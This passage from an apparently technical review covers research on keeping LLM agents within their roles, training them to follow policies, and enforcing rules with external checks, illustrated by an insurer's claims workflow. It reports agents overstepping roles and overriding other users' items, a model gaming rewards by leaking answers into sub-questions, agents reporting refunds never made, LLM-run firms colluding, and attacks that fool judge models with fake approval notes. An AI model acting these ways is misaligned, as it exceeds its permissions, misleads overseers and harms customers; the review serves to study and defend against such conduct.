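On another set of software descriptions, overstepping fell from 81.3 to 15.5 per cent with Qwen and from 62.3 per cent to zero with Llama. Zhou and colleagues' measure of task success rose much less, from 0.677 to 0.691 with Qwen and from 0.617 to 0.676 with Llama. It averages the share of programs without unfinished placeholders, the share that compile, and the similarity of the code to the description. None of these components shows whether a program does what the user asked. With Qwen, the share of programs that compile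 fell slightly, from 97.1 to 95.6 per cent.

### A test with a separate judge

*Mind Your Own Role* compares five methods and includes a better check on this kind of training. GPT-4o classified each trajectory, given all the role descriptions, by whether the agent had done another role's work. Its labels matched human labels in 96 to 100 per cent of cases on a sample from three ChatDev roles.

The researchers fine-tuned a separate LoRA adapter for each role on 800 examples of staying in role. With Qwen2.5-7B in ChatDev, the share of tasks in which an agent overstepped its role fell from 42.7 to 11.5 per cent, so the improvement doesn't depend on the decision marker. With Llama-3.1-8B in MetaGPT, another simulated software company, it fell only from 25.3 to 19.3 per cent. Since both the framework and the model changed, it isn't clear which made training less effective.

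Before training, overstepping was concentrated in a few roles. Across 2,000 tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, these were the rates in each framework:

| Framework | Roles that often overstepped | Highest rate among the other roles |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | Chief executive 35.7%, chief product officer 31.9%, code reviewer 18.5% | 1.4% |
| MetaGPT | Product manager 19.2%, project manager 15.7% | 2.1% |

Most of these agents discuss, manage or review work that another agent produces, and they may easily start producing it themselves, whereas a programmer is already doing the most concrete part of the job. In the claims office, the intake agent and the reviewer are probably the first roles to check for this.

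In ChatDev, tasks in which an agent overstepped its role had quality scores about 21 per cent lower than other tasks and took 86 per cent longer. This doesn't prove that overstepping caused the difference, because difficult tasks could lead to both overstepping and poor results.

### Keeping roles intact during reinforcement learning

Agents can also lose their roles while they train for better results. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, use a penalty called Role Anchor to prevent this. It compares the model's predictions under two prompts, one that describes the role and a neutral one that doesn't. For each possible next token v, the effect of the role prompt is:

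u(v) = log P(v | role prompt) − log P(v | neutral prompt)

Role Anchor centres the effect by subtracting its average across the most likely tokens. It then penalises the squared difference between the centred effect and its value before reinforcement learning.

Suppose the assessor must choose between sending a proposal to the reviewer and approving it. Before training, it sends the proposal with 90 per cent probability under the role prompt and 50 per cent under the neutral one. The centred effects are +1.10 for sending and −1.10 for approving. If reinforcement learning lowers the probability of sending under the role prompt to 60 per cent and leaves the neutral prediction unchanged, the effects shrink to +0.20 and −0.20, and the penalty is about 0.8.

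Cao and colleagues tried this with a 7B model that splits questions into sub-questions and a 0.5B model that answers them. When training rewarded only the final answer, the larger model learned to put the answer into its sub-questions, and the share containing it rose from 14 to 60 per cent. With Role Anchor, the share stayed at 14 per cent, but the two models answered 29.7 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 55.0 per cent without it. Averaged over three runs, Role Anchor removed 86 per cent of the accuracy gained from training.

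Role Anchor reduced accuracy less in a second system, where a reader had to answer from retrieved passages. Accuracy on ordinary questions was 38.0 per cent with Role Anchor and 44.7 per cent without it. To test whether the reader was using the passages, Cao and colleagues replaced passages with versions that implied the opposite answer. The reader followed the new evidence in 86.9 per cent of cases with Role Anchor and 58.9 per cent without it.

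Keeping an agent to its role probably hurts a workflow's results more when the other agents can't do their own jobs. If the insurer used a small, cheap assessor that couldn't price the damage, a more capable intake agent might learn to write the right sum on the form. Role Anchor would discourage this, but the assessor still couldn't price the damage.

Role Anchor preserves the original effect of the role prompt, including its flaws, which is why 14 per cent of the sub-questions still contained the answer. It also penalises moving a role into the weights. If the assessor learned to send 90 per cent of proposals to the reviewer even under the neutral prompt, the role prompt would have no further effect, and the penalty would rise to about 1.2. The method therefore suits developers who want agents to keep responding to written roles rather than those who want to remove the role prompt.

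### Learning the roles from past teamwork

In all these methods, a developer writes the roles. *ExRole* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead derives them from the trajectories of teams that search for answers to questions. For the MuSiQue benchmark, it starts with 64 trajectories and describes each turn with 30 numbers, such as how often the agent had searched, how long its messages were and whether it had found evidence.

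A small network uses these numbers to predict the agent's next action, whether it will find useful evidence later, and the team's final reward. The network therefore learns to represent turns with similar prospects in similar ways. A clustering algorithm then groups the turns, and a fixed set of rules matches each group to a template such as "Researcher", "Analyst" or "Verifier". Groups with many early searches, for instance, usually get the "Researcher" template. Each template provides an instruction for the agent's prompt and a marker that identifies the agent's role. The team of agents then trains with GRPO, and the turns that earned rewards receive extra credit.

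The main comparison includes teams with random role prompts and teams whose learned roles were shuffled. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on 200 questions per benchmark. The last row shows the simpler version of ExRole, in which all roles use the same LoRA adapter in the same way.

| System | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 16.5 | 36.5 | 27.0 |
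| Team without roles | 20.0 | 38.0 | 33.5 |
| Hand-written roles | 13.0 | 31.5 | 33.0 |
| Random role prompts | 16.5 | 36.0 | 34.5 |
| Learned roles, shuffled | 8.5 | 42.3 | 33.5 |
| Learned roles | 31.5 | 49.0 | 30.0 |

The team with learned roles did best on the first two benchmarks but worst on HotpotQA, where the agents had to search all of Wikipedia.

A further experiment makes the large lead on MuSiQue less convincing. Liu and colleagues trained four versions of the team, with and without learned roles and with and without the extra credit for turns. The full version answered 30.0 per cent of questions correctly, and the version with neither feature answered 29.0 per cent, a difference of two questions. In the main comparison, the team without roles answered only 20.0 per cent correctly. Most of the lead in the table therefore probably comes from reinforcement learning that the comparison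 teams lacked.

The shuffled team's low score on MuSiQue is also hard to attribute to its roles. In another test, Liu and colleagues gave each learned role to different agents and changed the speaking order, without further training. The system still answered 29.2 per cent of questions correctly on average. Researchers searched in 96.6 per cent of their turns and Verifiers in 61.3 per cent, and each role's behaviour changed little when another agent took it over. This is good evidence that the role instructions affect behaviour, but since all the agents share the same weights, it would be surprising if a role depended much on which agent had it.

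ExRole doesn't measure whether agents overstep their roles, and its method can't determine what an agent should be forbidden to do. If assessors in the insurer's archive had regularly approved their own small payments, the clustering might treat this as part of the assessor's role. An insurer could use learned roles to find a useful division of work but would still have to write the prohibitions itself.

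### New roles, long conversations and pressure

Zhou and colleagues tested their agents on new tasks but in the same two roles. *Mind Your Own Role* needed a new adapter for each role, and ExRole moved familiar roles between agents. None of these experiments tests whether an agent would keep to a role it had never trained on. An adapter trained only on a chief executive's messages is unlikely to learn to read role descriptions, because the role's limits never change during training.

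Research on fictional characters offers some indirect evidence. *RoleLLM* (2023) tested a trained model on ten characters that were absent from its training data. The model got better at imitating their speaking styles, but its knowledge of each character did not noticeably improve. Similarly, an agent given a new workflow role, such as reviewer, might sound like a reviewer without knowing what it is allowed to approve.

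Training on a few environments can also transfer badly. Fu, He and colleagues (2025) found in *AgentRefine* that existing training data for agents gave satisfactory results on familiar types of task but not on held-out ones. Their own data, with more varied environments and examples of agents correcting their mistakes, transferred better. To teach role adherence in general, the insurer could train on many invented roles and vary the limits attached to each title. If a "reviewer" may correct sums in one example but not in another, the agent has to read the role description. The insurer could then test the agent on a role left out of training, such as a salvage agent that may sell damaged goods but not set their minimum price.

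Long conversations pose a different problem, because the role prompt stays the same length while messages from other agents accumulate. Maliha and colleagues suggest that an agent may then start to imitate them. However, their main results compare different teams rather than early and late turns. With ordinary role prompts, agents stayed in role in 72.6 per cent of turns in a team of ten that ran on one model, and in 67.4 per cent in a team of twelve that ran on at least five families of models. Training might help in long conversations because the agent would depend less on a distant prompt, but Zhou and colleagues' tests ended after ten turns, while a disputed insurance claim can take hundreds.

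Other agents may also push an agent out of its role. In one of Maliha and colleagues' stress tests, an agent received a request to do another agent's job. Task success for the mixed team of twelve with ordinary role prompts fell from 59.2 to 42.5 per cent. These figures do not measure how often agents complied, and the agents had no special training to resist such requests.

*Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (2026) describes a more persistent kind of pressure in a simulated kitchen. One agent has hidden instructions to do its own job and also take over steps from its neighbours, so a slicer might load the pot too. If a colleague objects, the agent defends the takeover as efficient. Developers could use such an agent to test whether trained colleagues give up their work or insist on their roles.

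Even recent models have trouble keeping to boundaries stated in their prompts. In *Worse Together* (2026), teams of personal assistants prepared a joint order for several users. Under the house rules, an assistant could not change another user's items until that user's assistant had sent it a message. At least one assistant still overrode another user's items in 73 per cent of runs with Claude Opus 5 and 58 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5. More than 90 per cent of these changes came before any such message.

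Training on good examples might help here, because the assistants had the rule but failed to follow it. But the two ChatDev agents learned only from conversations in which both kept to their roles, so they had no examples of an agent refusing work that another tried to hand over.

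## Training agents to follow written policies and message formats

An agent has to know the rules of its job as well as keep to its role. An insurer's claims manual, for example, might set out what the cover includes, how to work out the excess and when a customer must confirm a settlement. Developers usually put such a policy document in the prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* that the policy makes up about 35 per cent of the input in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and that some commercial policies reach about 50,000 tokens. Policy internalisation means training a model until it can follow the policy without having the document in its prompt.

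### Sorting the rules before training

Liu and colleagues give each policy document a number. After training, the prompt contains general instructions, this number and the customer's request, and the model must act as if it could read the whole document. To prepare the training data, a language model splits the document into individual rules and sorts them into four types. The examples below come from an airline's policy.

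| Type of rule | Example | Main training material |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | A refund takes five to seven business days | Paraphrases, and questions with answers |
| Behaviour | Before changing a booking, the agent must list the details and get a "yes" | About 1,000 model responses per rule |
| Simple condition | The agent can cancel a trip only if the customer hasn't flown any part of it | About 5,000 worked cases per rule |
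| Complex condition | The number of free bags depends on membership level and cabin class | About 5,000 worked cases per rule |

To create a worked case, the language model generates a situation in which the rule applies, fills in details from a database and works out the right answer. The generated cases cover combinations that real records may lack. If a combination occurs in one claim in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 claims has a 37 per cent chance of not including it.

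Training has two stages. The first, continued pretraining, treats the new material as plain text and computes the loss on every token, including the questions. The second, supervised fine-tuning on full trajectories, computes the loss only on the agent's reasoning and actions.

### When training beats the prompt

Liu and colleagues tested the method on artificial policies whose complexity they could control. The hardest rules had conditions nested three deep. For example, an excess might depend on the type of damage, then the age of the pipe, then earlier claims. The table shows the percentage of requests for which the agent took every step correctly under policies with five tasks.

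| Model | Depth of conditions | Untrained, policy in prompt | Fine-tuning only, 1,000 trajectories | Fine-tuning only, 30,000 | Both stages, 1,000 | Both stages, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | 7 | 4 | 98 | 57 | 99 |
| | 2 | 4 | 3 | 59 | 43 | 90 |
| | 3 | 1 | 0 | 52 | 36 | 85 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 | 82 | 3 | 78 | 44 | 80 |
| | 2 | 62 | 2 | 42 | 27 | 57 |
| | 3 | 53 | 1 | 36 | 16 | 47 |

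Continued pretraining helped most when there were few trajectories or the rules were complex. But the full method used more data than the 1,000-trajectory columns indicate, because a policy of this size can also produce up to 125,000 worked cases.

Training worked much better than prompting only for Qwen2.5-32B, which could hardly use the policy in its prompt. Qwen3-32B did slightly worse after training at all three depths. It did better when trained on its own reasoning, scoring 58 per cent on the hardest policies, compared with 53 per cent with prompting.

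On the retail tasks in τ-bench, the trained Qwen3-32B succeeded 28.7 per cent of the time and the prompted version 27.0 per cent. These percentages are consistent with 33 and 31 successes in 115 tasks, so the practical benefit of training was an input about a third shorter rather than better performance.

### Learning with the policy in view

In *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), many of the same researchers extended the idea to models that also read images. Their method, TriMPI, adds reinforcement learning. The first stage is again continued pretraining, but with the full policy text before each question and answer. The second stage is fine-tuning on worked reasoning without the policy.

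The third stage modifies GRPO so that, for each question, the model writes half its attempts with the policy in the prompt and half without it. Training scores them all as one group and updates the model as if it had written every attempt without the policy. This helps when the model can't yet find the right answer without the policy. If eight attempts without the policy all fail but four of eight attempts with it succeed, those four get an advantage of +1.73, and the model becomes more likely to write the same answers without the policy.

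Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on six-level decision trees, which determine the answer from the shapes and colours in a picture, and on 24 rules for choosing the right version of a tool for each user. Before training, the model scored 13.2 per cent on trees described in words and 21.5 per cent on the tool rules, with the policy in its prompt. After training, it scored 65.9 and 81.1 per cent without the policy in its prompt. A stronger model may not need such training for every policy. Claude 4 Sonnet, now an old model, scored 90.1 per cent on the trees described in words with the policy in its prompt, but only 56.0 per cent on the tool rules.

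### When the policy changes

Suppose the insurer has trained its assessor to ask for a second reviewer on claims above £5,000. It then lowers the limit to £2,000 and puts the new rule in the prompt. The burst-pipe claim for £4,200 now needs a second reviewer, but its training inclines the assessor not to ask for one.

Liu and colleagues ran two tests of this kind on Qwen3-32B. In the override test, the prompt identifies the learned policy by number and lists the parts that have changed. In the substitution test, the prompt contains an entirely new policy. The table shows success rates in per cent after both stages of training, for policies with conditions nested three deep.

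| Training trajectories | Learned policy | Parts changed | Entirely new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 27 | 12 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 39 | 17 | 8 |
| 20,000 | 41 | 22 | 6 |
| 30,000 | 47 | 25 | 5 |

Models trained with only the fine-tuning stage scored zero on the override test, however many trajectories the training data included. The untrained model scored 53 per cent with the policy in its prompt.

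The most worrying result is in the last column. Before training, the model could follow over half of such requests from a document in its prompt, but afterwards it could follow only one in twenty. Its score on a general test of instruction-following fell only from 44 to 43 per cent, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the problem.

#### Why a learned rule can be hard to replace

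A new instruction has to outweigh the preference that training has created for the old rule. The strength of that preference can be measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of following the old rule. Suppose the new instruction would move an undecided assessor from 50 to 95 per cent in favour of the new rule, a shift of 2.94 in log-odds. The same shift would lower p to 32 per cent if training had raised it to 90 per cent, but only to 84 per cent if training had raised it to 99 per cent. This assumes that the instruction shifts the log-odds as much after training as before.

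The effect may shrink because the model no longer trains on prompts that contain policies. In Liu and colleagues' training data, a number replaces the policy document everywhere, so reading a policy never lowers the loss. The override prompt also repeats the number that the model has learned to associate with the old rules. Changing the number wouldn't solve the problem, though, because success was even lower with the substitution prompt, which doesn't mention the number.

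There is only weak direct evidence that learning a rule more firmly makes it harder to change. When the researchers left out the worked cases, override success rose from 25 to 27 per cent, which they attribute to weaker memorisation. This two-point difference comes from a single run and could be chance. In the table, override success also rises with more training, staying at roughly half the success rate on the learned policy. An override leaves most rules unchanged, so a model that knows the old policy better has an advantage on those rules.

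#### Old text can disrupt as much as new text

TriMPI handled policy changes better. For the trees, Wang and colleagues put a new policy in the prompt under the old name, and for the tools they changed the rules for choosing versions. In a separate test, they put the original policy back in the prompt. The results below are percentages for the GRPO version.

| Test | Trained, no policy in prompt | Original policy restored | Changed policy |
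|---|---|---|---|
| Trees described in words | 65.9 | 35.2 | 48.7 |
| Trees with example pictures | 84.7 | 69.9 | 82.7 |
| Tool rules | 81.1 | 66.8 | 63.0 |

On the tool rules, changing the policy lowered the score by 18 points, but restoring the original text also lowered it by 14. Much of the loss may therefore come from the presence of policy text, which the model has learned to work without, rather than from a conflict between rules. On both kinds of tree, the model scored higher with a new policy than with the one it had learned. The new trees may have been easier, since a model trained only by fine-tuning scored 25.2 per cent on the changed picture policies and 14.3 per cent on the originals.

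Neither team counted how often a wrong answer matched the old rule. The insurer could do this with claims between £2,000 and £5,000, where the two limits lead to different decisions. An assessor that skips the second reviewer is probably still following the old rule. If it rejects the claim or sends it to the wrong agent, the new text probably caused the error.

Making a model robust to old text could make it less responsive to new text. Wang and colleagues in *When Context Returns*, whose penalty reduces such disruption, show that restoring the original prompt can change the probability of any outcome by at most this much on average:

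√( ½ · average KL divergence between answers with and without the prompt )

With an average divergence of 0.02, the limit is 10 percentage points. The guarantee covers only the original prompt, and the study didn't test changed prompts. If the model learned to give policy text less weight in general, a changed policy would have little effect too. In one game where the prompt still helped the trained model, the penalty lowered its win rate with the prompt from 86.5 to 70.1 per cent.

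#### Training the habit of reading the policy

A developer can avoid the conflict by leaving the policy in the prompt and training the model to follow whichever version it receives. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for a food-delivery company in seven regions. Each training example includes the policy that applied at the time of the conversation. Two similar complaints can therefore have different right answers, and the model has to read the policy to choose between them.

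The training examples come from the model's own failures. A stronger outside model finds the first wrong decision in a conversation and proposes the smallest correction, which must pass a separate check. The model then answers again from the same point, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of a frozen copy that can see the correction. This resembles the context distillation of Ye and colleagues, except that the model being trained still sees the policy and lacks only the correction.

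After five rounds, inspection found faults in 1.97 per cent of the 31B model's simulated conversations, down from 6.42 per cent before the first round. The rate for GPT-5.4, which the 31B model was meant to replace, was 4.60 per cent. But GPT-5.4 completed more simulated cases correctly, with a combined score of about 96.8 per cent, compared with 94.1 per cent for the 31B model. The tests use only the current policy, so they don't show whether the model would change its decision if the policy changed.

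### A valid message can still be false

Agents using a message protocol must write in a form that software can read. Developers can train this with a format reward, which gives an attempt extra points if a program can parse it. TriMPI combines a format reward with a reward for the correct answer. Under GRPO, a format reward has less effect as the model improves, because it matters only when a group contains both valid and invalid attempts. If one message in 1,000 is invalid, only 0.8 per cent of groups of eight contain an invalid message.

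Constrained decoding works while the model is writing and needs no training. At each position, software determines which tokens the format allows, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest:

P′(v) = P(v) / Σ P(u), where the sum runs over all allowed tokens u

The message always has a valid form unless it hits the length limit. But the software can hide what the model would otherwise have written. Suppose a field accepts only "approve" or "return". The reviewer gives "approve" a probability of 6 per cent, "return" 2 per cent, and asking for a clearer photograph 92 per cent. The software rescales the probabilities of the two allowed values to total 100 per cent, so the reviewer approves the claim with a probability of 75 per cent. The insurer could prevent this by allowing a third value, such as "need more information".

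Neither method makes the content true. The following payment message fits its schema, the list of fields and the values they accept.

| Field | Accepted values | Assessor's entry | Facts of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Six digits | 204713 | The number is right |
| Amount | A positive sum in pounds | 4,200.00 | Only £3,950 is due after the excess |
| Approved by | "reviewer" | reviewer | The reviewer hasn't seen the claim |
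| Approval reference | "A" and four digits | A0318 | The reference belongs to another claim |
| Customer confirmed | "yes" or "no" | yes | Nobody has asked the customer |

This message would earn the full format reward despite its errors. Constrained decoding would force one of them, because the "Approved by" field accepts only "reviewer". A reward for the correct sum could teach the assessor to subtract the excess. The payment software should check the reviewer's own record for the approval instead of relying on the assessor's message.

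The TriMPI tool test measures this difference between form and content. A call to the wrong version of a tool has the same form as a call to the right one, and the trained model still chose the wrong tool or version in 14 per cent of cases. Similarly, in a simulation by Jiang and colleagues, a refund exists only if the software has carried it out, so an agent that reports a refund it never made fails the test.

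### Handing over, stopping and asking first

The airline policy in τ-bench tells an agent to transfer a customer to a human if, and only if, it can't handle the request itself. An agent can break this rule by transferring customers it could help or by failing to transfer those it can't, and training can easily push it too far in one direction. Jiang and colleagues used preference training, which teaches a model to favour the corrected decision over the wrong one. Their model began to hand customers over immediately, which ends the conversation before the agent can make any other mistake, and it passed only 15.1 per cent of simulated cases.

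Tests therefore need cases that call for a handover and cases that don't. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), the newer benchmark τ²-bench similarly separates tasks where the agent must refuse from tasks where it must act. The insurer could test stopping signals the same way, by counting the files the assessor closes before the repair bill arrives and the files it keeps working on after payment.

Asking for approval is harder to test because the agent must ask and then wait. In their τ-bench experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the agent all the customer's requirements at the start and no later replies, so the result doesn't show whether the trained model would wait for a "yes". Their automatic sorting also found only 55 per cent of the benchmark's behaviour rules, which include asking for confirmation, so many of these rules got no targeted training examples.

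### Measuring compliance over repeated runs

An agent can score well on a benchmark without getting a required approval. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that an agent succeeds in τ-bench if the final database matches the expected one. An agent that changes a booking without asking leaves the same database as one that asks first. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) also measures whether the agent gave the customer all essential information, but an agent can give that information without getting permission.

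Having a model judge the whole conversation isn't reliable either. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several evaluators with human judgements on τ²-bench. Their agreement scores on policy compliance were between 0.595 and 0.672, lower than the 0.688 they would have scored by calling every conversation compliant. The study recommends turning each clause of a policy into a check on single events. For the insurer, a program could find each payment in the log and look for an earlier approval of the same claim and amount.

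One successful run also says little about how reliably an agent follows a rule. The measure passᵏ estimates the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If c of n recorded attempts succeeded, *PolicyGuard* (2026) gives the formula, averaged over tasks, as

passᵏ = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An assessor that asks for approval in nine of ten attempts has a pass¹ of 0.9 but a pass⁴ of only 126/210, or 0.6.

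*PolicyGuard* reports that a system for checking contracts against company policies got 93.4 per cent of cases right in a single attempt and 92.1 per cent right in all of ten attempts. If its errors had been independent across attempts, the second figure would have been about 50 per cent, so the system mostly failed on the same cases each time. Liu and colleagues report only single runs, so their 85 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B on the hardest policies could mean that the model always handles the same 85 per cent of requests correctly, or that it has an 85 per cent chance of handling each request correctly. An insurer could find the first kind of error by testing each type of claim once, but it would need repeated tests to find the second.

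## What enforcement outside the model can guarantee

Tests can show how often the insurer's assessor asks for approval before paying. A check in the payment tool offers a stronger guarantee, because it blocks unapproved payments even when the assessor fails to ask.

This guarantee depends on four premises: every forbidden payment reaches the check, the check recognises it, the check stops it in time, and nobody overrides the decision.

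| Premise | What can happen in the claims office if it is false |
|---|---|
| The check sees every relevant action | The assessor pays through an old bank connection that bypasses the check |
| The check can decide the rule from what it sees | The check reads the sum but can't tell whether the assessor judged the damage fairly |
| The check acts before the effect | The £4,200 has left the account by the time the alarm goes off |
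| Whoever runs the check is honest | A manager exempts certain payments and deletes them from the log |

### Making the premises true

To ensure that every payment is checked, it is safer to give the bank credentials only to the payment service that runs the check than to hide other payment tools from the assessor. Hiding them isn't enough, because a hidden tool may still work if an agent calls it (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, 2026). *Proof of Execution* (2026) shows that restricting the credentials also gives a complete record of actions.

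A tool can also do more than its name suggests, as when a script that resizes photographs contacts the bank. *AgentBouncer* (2026) therefore intercepts the individual requests that a running tool makes to the operating system, and any request it refuses never takes effect. But a language model decides whether to allow some of these requests, so the system can intercept a harmful request and still let it through.

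Some facts become available only after an agent has made its plan. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a care robot that plans to visit three rooms. Software can check the plan against the house rules in advance, but it can't yet account for one room being closed later for a medical procedure. Similarly, the insurer's payment service must check at the moment of payment whether the reviewer has withdrawn an approval.

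Outsiders also need to know that the operator runs the check. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, run the agent and its check in a protected area of a computer, which produces a signed record of which code ran. This made responses and checks about 34 per cent slower on average. The signature proves that the check ran, but not that it worked. One of the content filters they used recognised only 54 per cent of unsafe messages, and a dishonest operator could look for inputs that get past it.

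### Which rules a check can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a check can enforce when it must decide on each action before any irreversible effect occurs. The check must never let a violation through, and it must never block or change anything in a sequence of actions that obeys the rule. The second requirement rules out a check that blocks everything.

Ray proves that a check can do both exactly when the rule meets two conditions:

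- Every violation becomes final at some particular action, so that nothing the agents do later can repair it.
- The check can tell from the actions so far, and from any facts it can reliably look up, whether the next action would be such a violation.

"No payment without a prior approval" meets both conditions. A payment without an approval breaks the rule at once, and the check only has to keep a list of unused approvals. On the burst-pipe claim, it would work like this:

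| Event | Unused approvals before it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor tries to pay £3,950 | None | Blocked |
| Reviewer approves £3,950 | None | The check adds the approval to its list |
| Assessor tries to pay £4,200 | £3,950 | Blocked |
| Assessor tries to pay £3,950 | £3,950 | Paid, and the approval is used up |
| Assessor tries to pay £3,950 again | None | Blocked |

A small change to a rule, such as reversing the order of two steps, can make it unenforceable. Suppose the customer must confirm every payment after it is made. When the assessor proposes a payment, the check has to allow it because the confirmation may still come. If it never comes, the check can't reverse the payment. The insurer can solve this by requiring confirmation before the payment.

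The rule "no misleading message" fails for a different reason. The violation is final once the agent sends the message, but no program can reliably decide whether a text will mislead its reader. Ray discusses the similar case of a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients. A model has to judge the content, and it will sometimes miss violations and sometimes block harmless messages. With the same information, reducing one kind of mistake eventually increases the other. If a judge misses 5 per cent of misleading messages and its mistakes are independent, an agent that tries to send 20 of them has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one through.

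Ray tested 23 models as judges on 97 legitimate instructions and 35 attacks. When Ray set Gemma-2-9B's threshold to miss at most 10 per cent of attacks, the model missed about 1 per cent but also blocked 78 per cent of the legitimate instructions. The threshold was this strict partly because the method has to allow for chance in such a small sample of attacks. In another test, Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had already given approval, and the share of attacks missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges.

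Blocking also changes what an agent does next. When Ray placed a judge in front of a working agent, successful attacks fell from 4.7 to 0.4 per cent of runs. But the judge blocked 78 per cent of the agent's actions, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent. In a paired comparison, 34 attacks succeeded only without the judge and five succeeded only with it. An insurer therefore can't predict how well a check will work from old logs alone.

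Even an exact check enforces only the rule someone wrote. If the insurer limits single payments to £500, the assessor can split a £4,200 payment into nine smaller ones. Checking a running total for each claim would prevent this, and Ray's theory covers such totals. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that run-time monitors are practical but provide guarantees only for the next step or a short stretch of a task.

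Long rulebooks can also contain mistakes. The policy used in the experiments in *Tether* (2026) has 24 rules and many exceptions. In *Tether*, a language model tries to prove that a policy always prevents a given outcome, and the proof checker Lean verifies the proof. This can reveal a gap in the rules, but someone must first think of the outcome to test.

### How many written rules code can check

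Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, estimated how many requirements ordinary program code can enforce. They call checks written in such code symbolic guardrails, as opposed to models that judge an agent's behaviour. Of 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security, 61 per cent had no stated requirements for the agent and 24 per cent had only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". The researchers then examined three sets of precise requirements.

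| Benchmark | Agent's job | Requirements that code can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Customer service | 42 of 51 |
| CAR-bench | Voice assistant in a car | 17 of 18 |
| MedAgentBench | Managing medical records | 34 of 57 |

Code could enforce 74 per cent of all the requirements, or 86 per cent excluding the medical ones, which language models wrote. These figures come from benchmarks, so a real company's rules may differ. For 95 per cent of the enforceable requirements, simple measures were enough, such as comparing a tool call with the database, restricting the message format or having the software ask the user for confirmation.

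The remaining requirements concerned tone, invented information, common sense and the order of a conversation. For example, an airline agent had to ask for the customer's details before asking about the trip. Code can block a booking until it has both, but it can't easily control the order of questions in free conversation. Dennis and colleagues trained this kind of procedure into model weights, so training and enforcement can cover different parts of the same job.

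When the rules were only in the prompt, agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20 to 78 per cent of tasks, depending on the model, tools and task. On τ²-bench, the rate was 52 per cent for GPT-4o and 20 per cent for the newer GPT-5. The code checks reduced the rate to zero, but this was certain because the same checks defined what counted as a violation.

Enforcement didn't make the agents less useful. GPT-5's success rate rose from 59 to 72 per cent on CAR-bench and stayed about the same on τ²-bench. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent reads why its action failed and tries a permitted one. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also finds that small checks can raise task success by stopping mistakes that would damage the database.

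Enforcement outside the model can make agents safer but less likely to complete their tasks. Millstone and colleagues tested a check that controls both what agents do and what data they receive. Across 3,621 trials with four models, it cut the share of runs with a forbidden action or a leak of protected data from 57.6 to 0.2 per cent in the main comparison. But the share of runs in which agents fulfilled the request fell from 79.1 to 60.9 per cent. The agents received no explanation when the check refused an action, which may have made recovery harder. Some of the successes lost under the check had involved breaking the rules, and the share of runs that were both useful and safe rose by about 22 percentage points.

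In four answers, an agent worked out a protected value it had never received. A check can remove a customer's bank balance from a file, but it can't always stop an agent from inferring the balance from the rest of the file.

### Fines for firms that collude

Two experiments in groups of agents compared enforcement against weaker controls, namely prompts or the models' existing dispositions. Neither trained a model to follow the rule, so they can't show whether training it into the weights would have worked as well as enforcement.

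In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated markets with two firms and two goods. A language model ran each firm and chose how much of each good to produce in every round. The price fell as total output rose:

price = α − total output / β

The firms saw each other's past output. They could earn more by dividing the market, so that each produced mostly one good and faced little competition. Two measures reveal such a division:

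concentration = s₁² + s₂²

specialisation = standard deviation of a firm's output across the goods / its mean output

Here s₁ and s₂ are the firms' shares of the market for one good. Equal shares give a concentration of 0.5, and shares of 80 and 20 per cent give 0.68. The researchers compared both measures with the competitive equilibrium, where neither firm could gain by changing its output alone. If the equilibrium concentration is 0.5, a value of 0.68 is a relative excess of 0.36. They combined the excesses into a collusion tier from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

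In the first condition, the firms had no rule against collusion. In the second, their prompts prohibited it. In the third, a program monitored the market, issued warnings and fines, and could suspend a firm. Each condition had 90 runs, with pairs drawn from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Average over runs | No rule | Written prohibition | Monitored sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
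| Share of runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Excess concentration | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Excess specialisation, more specialised firm | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |

The prohibition made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The researchers call this condition "Constitutional", but it was only a prompt and involved no training. They propose training agents on the sanctions as future work.

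Sanctions reduced collusion but didn't prevent it, because the program fined a firm only after it had sold its goods. The program imposed 427 fines and 12 suspensions, but almost a quarter of the runs still reached one of the two highest tiers. The firms also received a notice every round about their status and how to avoid penalties, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices. Because the program monitored the same two measures that define the tiers, firms might have learned to lower those measures while colluding in some other way.

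As with penalties in training, sanctions can deter a firm that cares only about profit if their expected cost covers the gain:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability of a penalty, S is its cost and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding.

### Crime in a simulated town

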